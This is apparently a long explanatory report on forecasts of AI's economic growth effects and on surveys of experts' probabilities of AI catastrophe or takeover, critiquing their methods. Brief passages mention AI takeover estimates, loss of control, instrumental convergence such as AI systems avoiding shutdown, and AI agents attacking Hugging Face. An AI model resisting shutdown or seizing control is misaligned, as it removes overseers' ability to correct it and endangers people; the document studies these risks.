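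The panel expects less acceleration in poorer countries. Emerging and developing economies grew by 4.4% in 2025, and the median expert expects close to 6% in 2050 even if AI progress is rapid. Countries have often escaped poverty by moving workers from farms into factories, and some panelists feared that robots would bring factory work back to rich countries.

Faster growth could come from better inventions and from AI doing the work. Normally, extra machines help less and less unless a firm also hires people to use them. For example, a second computer does little for one accountant. If AI does the accounting, a firm can expand by buying more computers, and use the profits to buy still more. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) shows that even a standard textbook model of the economy can then produce explosive growth.

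Most economists don't expect that to happen. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked for detailed forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The table gives each group's median forecast of annual US growth, averaged over the five years before 2030 and the five years before 2050.

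| Group | 2030, all things considered | 2030, rapid AI progress | 2050, all things considered | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| US public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups nearly agree about 2030, partly because none of them thought rapid progress was the most likely scenario. Economists gave it a 14% chance on average, and superforecasters about 13%. They answered before the speed-up that Amodei described in September 2026, and might now give the rapid scenario a higher probability. That would raise their overall forecasts, but not necessarily their forecasts of what would happen in that scenario. Economists who expected little acceleration pointed to slow adoption, ageing populations, possible shortages of infrastructure, and the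 long time earlier technologies took to affect growth.

The researchers invited nearly 4,900 experts, and only about 3% completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, but adjusting for this made little difference to the results. The economists were also unsure of their own forecasts, with a typical range of 1% to 7% for the rapid scenario in 2050.

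### Acemoglu's estimate and the replies to it

Daron Acemoglu's estimate is much lower than any of these. In 2024 he calculated that realistic near-term use of AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. Over ten years that adds up to about 0.7%.

The method multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the savings on that work. For example, using invented figures, if AI affected 5% of all work and made it 15% cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.75%, or about 0.075 percentage points a year over ten years. Karger and colleagues explain that Acemoglu's figure is low because he judged that most of the tasks AI could affect had low value, were too hard to automate reliably, or both.

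Other economists assume AI can affect a larger share of tasks. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, using estimates of what GPT-4 could do with supporting software, estimated a gain of 0.5 to 1.3 points a year. A team at the OECD found 0.25 to 0.6 points after allowing for industries that use little AI. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, estimated at a Harvard event in September 2026 that current models could add 1.8 points to annual growth in output per worker, according to *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (Zhao, 2026). McCrory's figure is not directly comparable with Acemoglu's, because output per worker also rises when firms buy more equipment. McCrory's estimate is also based on the tasks people bring to Anthropic's models, which are probably the ones AI does best.

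Acemoglu's estimate is now a weak guide to the long run, because it describes near-term use of 2024's AI and today's systems can do far more. His method also leaves out AI that speeds up research, which Amodei expects to produce most of the medical benefits. But some of Acemoglu's doubts still apply, because firms have to reorganise before they gain much from new technology. McCrory acknowledged that large firms often have to organise their data before AI can use it.

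Moll and Imas make a stronger case for moderate growth, because they accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively. They think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable expectation. For double-digit growth, they argue, five things would all have to happen:

1. Firms automate work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things AI makes cheap.
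3. Customers can afford the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

Legal advice illustrates the second condition. If AI made it almost free, people would not buy a thousand times as much. They would spend the savings on other things, such as housing or care from another person, which AI may not make much cheaper. Those parts of the economy would then hold back overall growth.

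The two economists have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. A win would rule out only the most extreme forecasts, since they would win even if growth reached 12%.

Anthropic published its own scenarios in *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) in September 2026. US output would reach about $33.6 trillion in January 2030 without AI, $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in the substantial one and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one. Output was about $31 trillion in January 2026, so these figures imply average annual growth of roughly 2.0%, 2.4%, 4.1% and 9.4%, respectively.

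Growth on that scale might not make most people richer. Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026) states the danger in its title. McCrory said that in the extreme case, workers' share of national income would fall from 60% to about 45%. If that happened by 2030, workers as a group would earn about $20 trillion, almost exactly what they would earn without AI. Nearly all the extra income would go to the owners of companies and other capital.

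### What Anthropic's staff and the public expect

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of Anthropic's staff with those of US adults in August 2026. Of the staff who responded, 91% said AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

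The two samples also differed in size and answer options. The survey covered 10,980 adults from an online panel and 1,334 staff, according to a Korean summary by Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*. The public could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did so, depending on the question. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. The researchers left out the "don't know" answers, so the share of all adults who expect a Nobel-level discovery is probably closer to a third. When the pollsters asked a new sample of the public in September, the reported share expecting such a discovery had risen from 39% to 44%.

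The researchers also entered each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. The median staff member's answers implied US growth of 17.1% in 2030, and the median adult's implied 5.4%. But when Karger and colleagues asked the public directly about growth over the five years to 2030, the median answer was 2.4%. The surveys used different samples and periods, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the high growth comes from the model. Either people don't see the full consequences of their own beliefs about AI, or the model leaves out obstacles they expect.

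### Where executives expect more than the panels

Amodei's predictions go well beyond those of the median expert on the panel, even when the panel assumes rapid progress.

| Outcome | Amodei | Median LEAP expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Nearly all of it preventable or treatable within 5–10 years of powerful AI | 80% fewer deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 than in 2023 |
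| Length of life | About 150 years, on the same timescale | 95 years in the US by 2100 |
| Growth in rich countries | Perhaps 10–15% a year | 5% in 2050 |
| Growth in poorer countries | 20% a year in a "dream scenario" | Close to 6% in 2050 |

Some of this gap exists because Amodei's essay describes what could happen if everything goes right, while a median forecast is a person's middle estimate. The median LEAP expert sees a one-in-ten chance that growth in advanced economies will reach at least 10% in 2050, so many panelists may see Amodei's future as possible but unlikely. Hassabis's hope of ending all disease within about a decade also goes further than the panel's median forecasts.

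Different expectations about AI's abilities probably explain little of the remaining difference between predictions. The AI in Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario is nearly as capable as Amodei's "powerful AI", yet economists who assume that scenario still expect only 3.5% growth by 2050.

People at AI companies may expect too much of AI because they see it used where its effects are strongest. Moll and Imas suspect that they extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of Anthropic's staff say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. A programmer whose two-day tasks now take a morning could easily overestimate how much AI will help a nurse or a builder.

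The panels could be making the opposite mistake. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two sides may disagree because of their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI. Someone who starts from a long record of steady growth will need strong evidence to predict a break with it. But people did all the research during that period, so the record may be a poor guide if machines take over most research.

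Growth in 2030 will be an early test, long before anyone can check the forecasts for 2100. Economists expect about 3% a year even if AI progress is rapid, while the answers of Anthropic's staff imply 17%.

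## How likely do researchers and forecasters think a catastrophe is?

Median answers in the main surveys range from less than 1% to 25%. The surveys covered different groups of people, and their questions described different outcomes.

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought experts and superforecasters together to forecast the risk of catastrophe and try to change one another's minds. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and published the results in a journal as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk polled its attendees. The LEAP panel gave its forecasts in May and June 2026.

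| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | By when | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes human extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| XPT, 2022 | AI experts and superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| XPT, 2022 | AI experts and superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2.1% |
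| LEAP, 2026 | Experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Summit survey, 2026 | 59 attendees | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

### What AI researchers said in 2023

Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. They gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The 2024 preprint of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), gives the results for each:

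- AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment: median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people)
- People's inability to control advanced AI causes it: median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 people)
- AI causes it within the next 100 years: median 5%, mean 14.4% (655 people)

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people answer 5% and one answers 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%. The median better reflects what a typical researcher thinks.

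The first two results conflict, because extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Chance probably doesn't explain the conflict, since the same two questions produced the same two medians in 2022. People may give higher figures when a question describes how the disaster would happen. If a change of wording can double the median, a difference of a few percentage points between two surveys means little.

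They also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, as Müller and Bostrom's respondents had, but assuming machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%, with a mean of 9%. On this question, 38% of people gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, compared with between 41% and 51% on the three extinction questions.

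About 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

The median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of researchers who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, even though researchers as a group came to expect faster progress. In the same period, the year by which they gave a 50% chance of machines that could do every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

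### Who answered and who didn't

Only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part. If worried people were more likely to respond, the results would exaggerate how worried the field is. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated the possible size of this effect in a comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. If researchers who see at least a 10% risk were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, their share would appear to be 40% when it was really just under 20%.

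Katja Grace, who leads the survey for the research project AI Impacts, writes in the project's *FAQ* that she thinks a bias that large is unlikely. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few could have quit in protest. The median answer among people who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines was 5%, the same as for everyone else.

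That last result is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the 5% median. But it also makes the median less informative, because estimates from people who have hardly thought about a question are not very reliable.

Some researchers declined to take the survey because of their views. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined, objecting that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. AI Impacts found that about 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, though some may have just been busy.

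By contrast, a University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team concluded that existential threats were not their main concern, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* AI Impacts reports that the survey's response rate was only 4%, so it may also be biased.

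The two findings are compatible because a researcher can think extinction 5% likely and still worry more about something that is already happening. When Grace and colleagues asked about specific dangers, 86% of respondents said that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern.

The 2023 answers are now old. AI Impacts has since published results from its 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. But even the 2024 respondents answered long before AI agents attacked Hugging Face and Amodei reported that AI was speeding up its own development.

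Researchers may have become more cautious since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two surveys asked different questions, so this is weak evidence of a shift.

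### The tournament that didn't produce agreement

The XPT was the first large comparison of experts with superforecasters on these risks. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams. The organisers rewarded participants for persuading others.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed over 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% for experts and 2.1% for superforecasters.

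Grace and colleagues also report that the median XPT estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks and 4.75% among people who study existential risk in general. These groups were small. The margin of error around the AI experts' 3% ran from about 0.5% to 10%, so the gap between their estimate and the superforecasters' could be much smaller or larger than it looks.

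The two sides barely moved towards each other after months of debate and millions of written words. Two people who respect each other's judgment would normally both be expected to adjust their views when they find that they disagree. Participants had heard the other side's arguments at length, so ignorance of them can't explain the gap. Events did not soon settle which side was right about extinction, although both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve.

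### What the LEAP panel said in 2026

LEAP's ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It used the XPT's threshold for a catastrophe but asked for conditional forecasts, depending on how quickly AI advances by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported these answers from the median expert:

- **Slow progress:** a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100
- **Rapid progress:** a 1% chance by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

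The experts think rapid progress would make a catastrophe about twelve times as likely by 2030, and five times as likely by 2050 or 2100. Even if progress is rapid, the median expert thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will not cause a catastrophe on this scale this century.

Combining these forecasts into one number requires estimating how likely each scenario is. If moderate progress carries a risk in between, the overall chance by 2100 is between 2% and 10%. If the summer's speed-up has made rapid progress more likely, the estimate should be closer to 10%.

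Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective measures in time to prevent one that killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction would offer some protection, but it would not stop a company from building a dangerous system and using it internally.

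The LEAP experts seem less worried overall than the AI experts in the XPT. Their 10% applies only if progress is rapid, whereas the XPT experts' 12% covered every possible rate of progress. This doesn't show that AI experts have become less worried since 2022, because LEAP's experts include many economists and policy specialists.

### AI's share of the total risk

The panel also forecast the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts that chance at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for a catastrophe that AI directly causes. The institute divided each person's figure for AI by their figure for all causes. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

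These shares depend partly on how people classify a disaster. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed a billion people, one panelist might count it as an AI catastrophe and another as a pandemic. Some panelists thought AI was becoming so involved in every kind of danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought risks that don't depend on AI were large in their own right.

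### Smaller disasters

The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance of a much smaller disaster by the end of 2050: an AI "harm event" that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. A single airliner crash caused by faulty AI could qualify. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public said 35%.

In the XPT, superforecasters gave much lower figures for extinction than AI experts did, but here they gave a slightly higher figure than LEAP's experts. They evidently think AI could do harm, but they seem to doubt that the harm would grow large enough to kill a large part of humanity.

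Both groups said that if such an event happens by 2050, there is a 50% chance it happens by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall chance of 31% by 2035 for experts and 35% for superforecasters. Panelists most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems that use AI.

A low threshold also helps explain the high estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a late-2025 study of 272 experts. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 if no new safety measures were adopted. Either $100 billion in losses or a million deaths was enough to count as catastrophic, whereas LEAP's definition of a catastrophe requires more than 800 times as many deaths.

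### What people who work on existential risk think

The highest survey figures come from people who work on the problem. In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit for leaders in the field asked attendees beforehand to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

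The question did not mention AI, so the answers also include risks such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Respondents also had different ideas of what counts as disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, and said it might not be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. An average of their answers therefore combines extinction with futures that some respondents would accept.

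People who think the risk is negligible rarely spend their careers on it, so a survey like this would show high figures even if most experts were unconcerned. Critics also complained that the organisers had mostly invited people from one school of thought within the field. But these respondents had probably thought about the question far longer than the typical AI researcher in 2023. The survey is a good record of what such specialists believe, but it can't show how common their beliefs are among AI experts.

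The attendees' median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. They defined AGI as AI able to fully automate over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Attendees who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risk estimates, but the relationship was weak.

### Individual researchers

The best-known individual estimates cover an even wider range than the surveys, and most come without a precise definition or a date.

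Axios reported in September 2026 that Geoffrey Hinton puts p(doom) at 10% to 20%. But he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

Yoshua Bengio's best-known figure dates from 2023, when he gave a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). "Catastrophic" could include disasters that humanity would survive, so his figure is not necessarily higher than Hinton's. It also predates three years of rapid progress in AI.

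Axios reports, without giving a date, that AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put p(doom) at 99.99%, which leaves a 0.01% chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe. The most pessimistic respondent in the summit survey left a 5% chance. To be as confident as Yampolskiy, someone would need to be almost sure that no technical solution, international agreement or lucky accident could prevent disaster.

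Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a conditional prediction. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, the institute's president, is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means superintelligence made with anything like present methods. Someone could agree completely and still have a low p(doom) if they expected governments to stop anyone from building it.

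In April 2023 Christiano published unusually detailed estimates. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would somehow have irreversibly damaged its future by then. His p(doom) could therefore be either 20% or 46%, depending on whether "doom" means most humans dying or humanity irreversibly damaging its future.

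In September 2026, Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. This sounds more urgent than his 2023 estimates, but "meaningful" could mean 5% or 50%.

Some researchers who have worked at AI companies are at least as worried as Hinton. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. A leading Anthropic researcher gave a similar figure, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

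*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams thought such measures had an even chance of happening and would remove the risk entirely, his overall estimate would be 35%.

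Humanity could lose control of AI without going extinct. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill about half of the people then alive, on average, and carry about a 25% chance of human extinction. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about a 9% chance of extinction, although Greenblatt's estimate covers the 300 years after a takeover.

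## What do these probabilities mean, and why do they differ so much?

Someone who gives a 5% chance that AI will cause extinction thinks it is about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of twenty. Risk researchers call this a *subjective probability*, which expresses how unsure a person is. An insurer can give a driver a 5% chance of an accident this year because about five in every hundred similar drivers had one in past years, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count. Two people can give different figures for extinction without either making a mistake, because they may know different things or weigh the same evidence differently.

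People who can't settle on one figure can give a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains such ranges with coin flips. A person who puts a risk between 25% and 50% thinks it is at least as likely as getting two heads in two flips, and no more likely than getting heads in one flip.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). Each person judges how soon advanced AI will arrive, how hard alignment is and how well governments will respond.

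### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on these figures. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, and they don't mind if researchers or companies make such forecasts. But they argue that a government must justify its restrictions to the people who lose out. A firm that relies on freely downloadable AI models, for example, could reasonably ask why it should give them up because of somebody's guess.

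One way to justify an estimate is to look at past cases, but we can learn little from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people could control a superintelligence. Another is to use a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI and the governments that might regulate it. A third is to rely on personal judgment, which varies widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%.

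Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that forecasters' track records can show whose judgment to trust about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true figure is lower, and so would overstate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold. Yet if both forecast a mixture of likely and unlikely events, showing reliably that the first was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

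These numbers are so large mainly because few events in the mixture are rare. A test using only rare events would be much quicker. If a forecaster gave 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each and none happened, that would be good evidence of exaggeration, because correct forecasts would lead to that result only about 5% of the time. The harder problem is that someone who is good at forecasting other rare events may not be good at forecasting AI.

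Narayanan and Kapoor would still trust superforecasters more than AI experts if they had to choose. Later evidence gives little support for this preference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people often go into AI research believing that AI will change the world, and because in some circles a high p(doom) shows commitment to the cause. They set aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, arguing that the burden of proof is on people who want restrictions. That is a reasonable burden of proof, but it isn't evidence that the estimates are too high.

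Errors in these estimates matter a great deal because the possible loss is so large. A 1% chance of extinction means a hundred times as many expected deaths as a 0.01% chance. A government that weighed policies by expected deaths could justify far more drastic measures at 1% than at 0.01%, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth.

### Why people use them anyway

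Katja Grace defends the AI Impacts survey by arguing that governments can't avoid guessing about the future, because leaving a technology alone is also a decision. She treats researchers' answers as rough estimates, and thinks they are useful partly because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make a forecast when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied that uncertainty "cuts both ways", because if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. This is a good objection, because a policy chosen only for a low-risk world could fail badly in a dangerous one.

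Hickman (2024) wrote *A case for nuanced risk assessment* as a direct reply while working for the forecasting site Metaculus. She argues that words such as "negligible" mean different things to different people, while numbers make disagreements clear. Numbers can also show how opinion changes as evidence arrives. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The figure rose to 45% by 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. But wars are much more common than AI catastrophes, and forecasters had troop movements to watch, so this success doesn't show that p(doom) estimates are accurate.

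A wide range of estimates can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose a safeguard is worth its cost whenever the risk of catastrophe is above 0.1%. Two people who put the risk at 0.4% and 20% should both want it, though they might reasonably disagree about halting AI development, which costs far more. When nobody can give a precise probability, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly recommends finding out which assumptions matter, what evidence would change the assessment, and which measures would work across the plausible cases.

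### Definitions, dates and conditions

Some of the disagreement arises because people are estimating different things. The AI Impacts question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, and Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the researchers' 5% refers to literal extinction. The XPT's extinction question did not include disempowerment.

Respondents may also have different disasters in mind. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

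The period a prediction covers matters because even a small yearly risk adds up. If the risk were 0.1% every year, the chance of catastrophe would be about 7% by 2100 and 63% over a thousand years. A person who gives 7% for this century and a person who gives 63% for the next millennium could therefore agree about the yearly risk.

Estimates can also differ because people disagree about which conditions are likely, even when they agree on the risk under each one. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. One thinks rapid and slow progress are equally likely, so her overall estimate is half of 10% plus half of 2%, or 6%. The other gives rapid progress a 90% chance, so his estimate is 9.2%.

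This works for one person's beliefs, but not exactly for the medians of a survey. Imagine three people who think that only rapid progress is dangerous:

| Person | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if progress is rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| B | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| C | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Median | 50% | 10% | 1% |

Multiplying the median chance of rapid progress by the median risk gives 5%, five times the true median of their overall estimates.

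### A disputed question on the LEAP survey

In its 2025 LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average answer was 23%. The institute reported this as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, though it had not asked experts for that probability.

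A person's forecast of the share of panelists who will choose "rapid" can differ from the probability she gives to rapid progress. Suppose she thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it if it isn't. Her best forecast of the share choosing "rapid" is then 36%.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), the blogger titotal suspected that many panelists had answered the simpler question by mistake, and one superforecaster admitted doing so. The institute corrected the wording of its announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

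The institute defended the question, arguing that although people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, researchers will be able to count the panelists' votes and reward accurate forecasts. The institute's Ezra Karger added that the problem had no large effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the other results. But the 23% is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many panelists understood the question, and it would be a mistake to use it as the chance of a rapid world in a calculation like the one above.

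Wording can have a much larger effect than this. AI Impacts describes an earlier study in which one group gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when researchers asked for answers in the form "1 in X" and listed examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning. Grace points out that this is a single, surprising result, and that AI researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. The examples may have helped people express very small probabilities, or led them to think a very small answer was correct.

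### Who answers

Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 11 March 2026. Respondents answered almost the same question that had produced a median of 5% among AI researchers. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both before and after the talk, and their median beforehand was about 50%.

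People who spend an evening at a talk with that title are probably more worried than most. Two changes to the question may also have raised the figure. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which rules out the government action that might prevent a disaster. They also had to choose from seven ranges, five of them above 20%, while the AI researchers could write any number.

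After the event the median rose to about 70%, but the mean rose by only about six percentage points. Most people didn't change their answer; 54 gave the same one, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. Soares was the speaker, a co-author of the book and an author of the study, so some people may have felt that they ought to agree with him. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put counterarguments to him on stage.

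### How much people know about the arguments

Newcomers at the Harvard event changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This suggests that hearing the arguments can make newcomers more worried, at least in the short term.

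In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for a similar pattern among 111 AI experts, including academics, engineers and safety researchers. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any goal.

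Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field found two broad outlooks. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, while others expected future systems to act as agents with drives of their own. The first group knew less about safety research, and Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they are unfamiliar with the arguments.

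The evidence for this is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only -0.23, so knowledge of the idea accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. People may also read more about safety because they are already worried. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

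Field also ran a better test of cause and effect by randomly assigning participants one of four short readings. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. None clearly changed their views. This makes it harder to blame the disagreement mainly on ignorance, though a short passage may be too little to change an expert's mind.

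### Two camps that understood each other

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) tested whether much longer discussion would help. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI, all experts on the subject, and 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were subject experts. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

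| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the discussions | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, afterwards | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| A severe bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

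An existential catastrophe here meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between their forecasts doesn't show how divided experts are in general. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the gap stayed so large.

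Both groups expected very capable AI this century. They disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer, partly because that question also covered less extreme outcomes, such as the loss of half the population or very low well-being.

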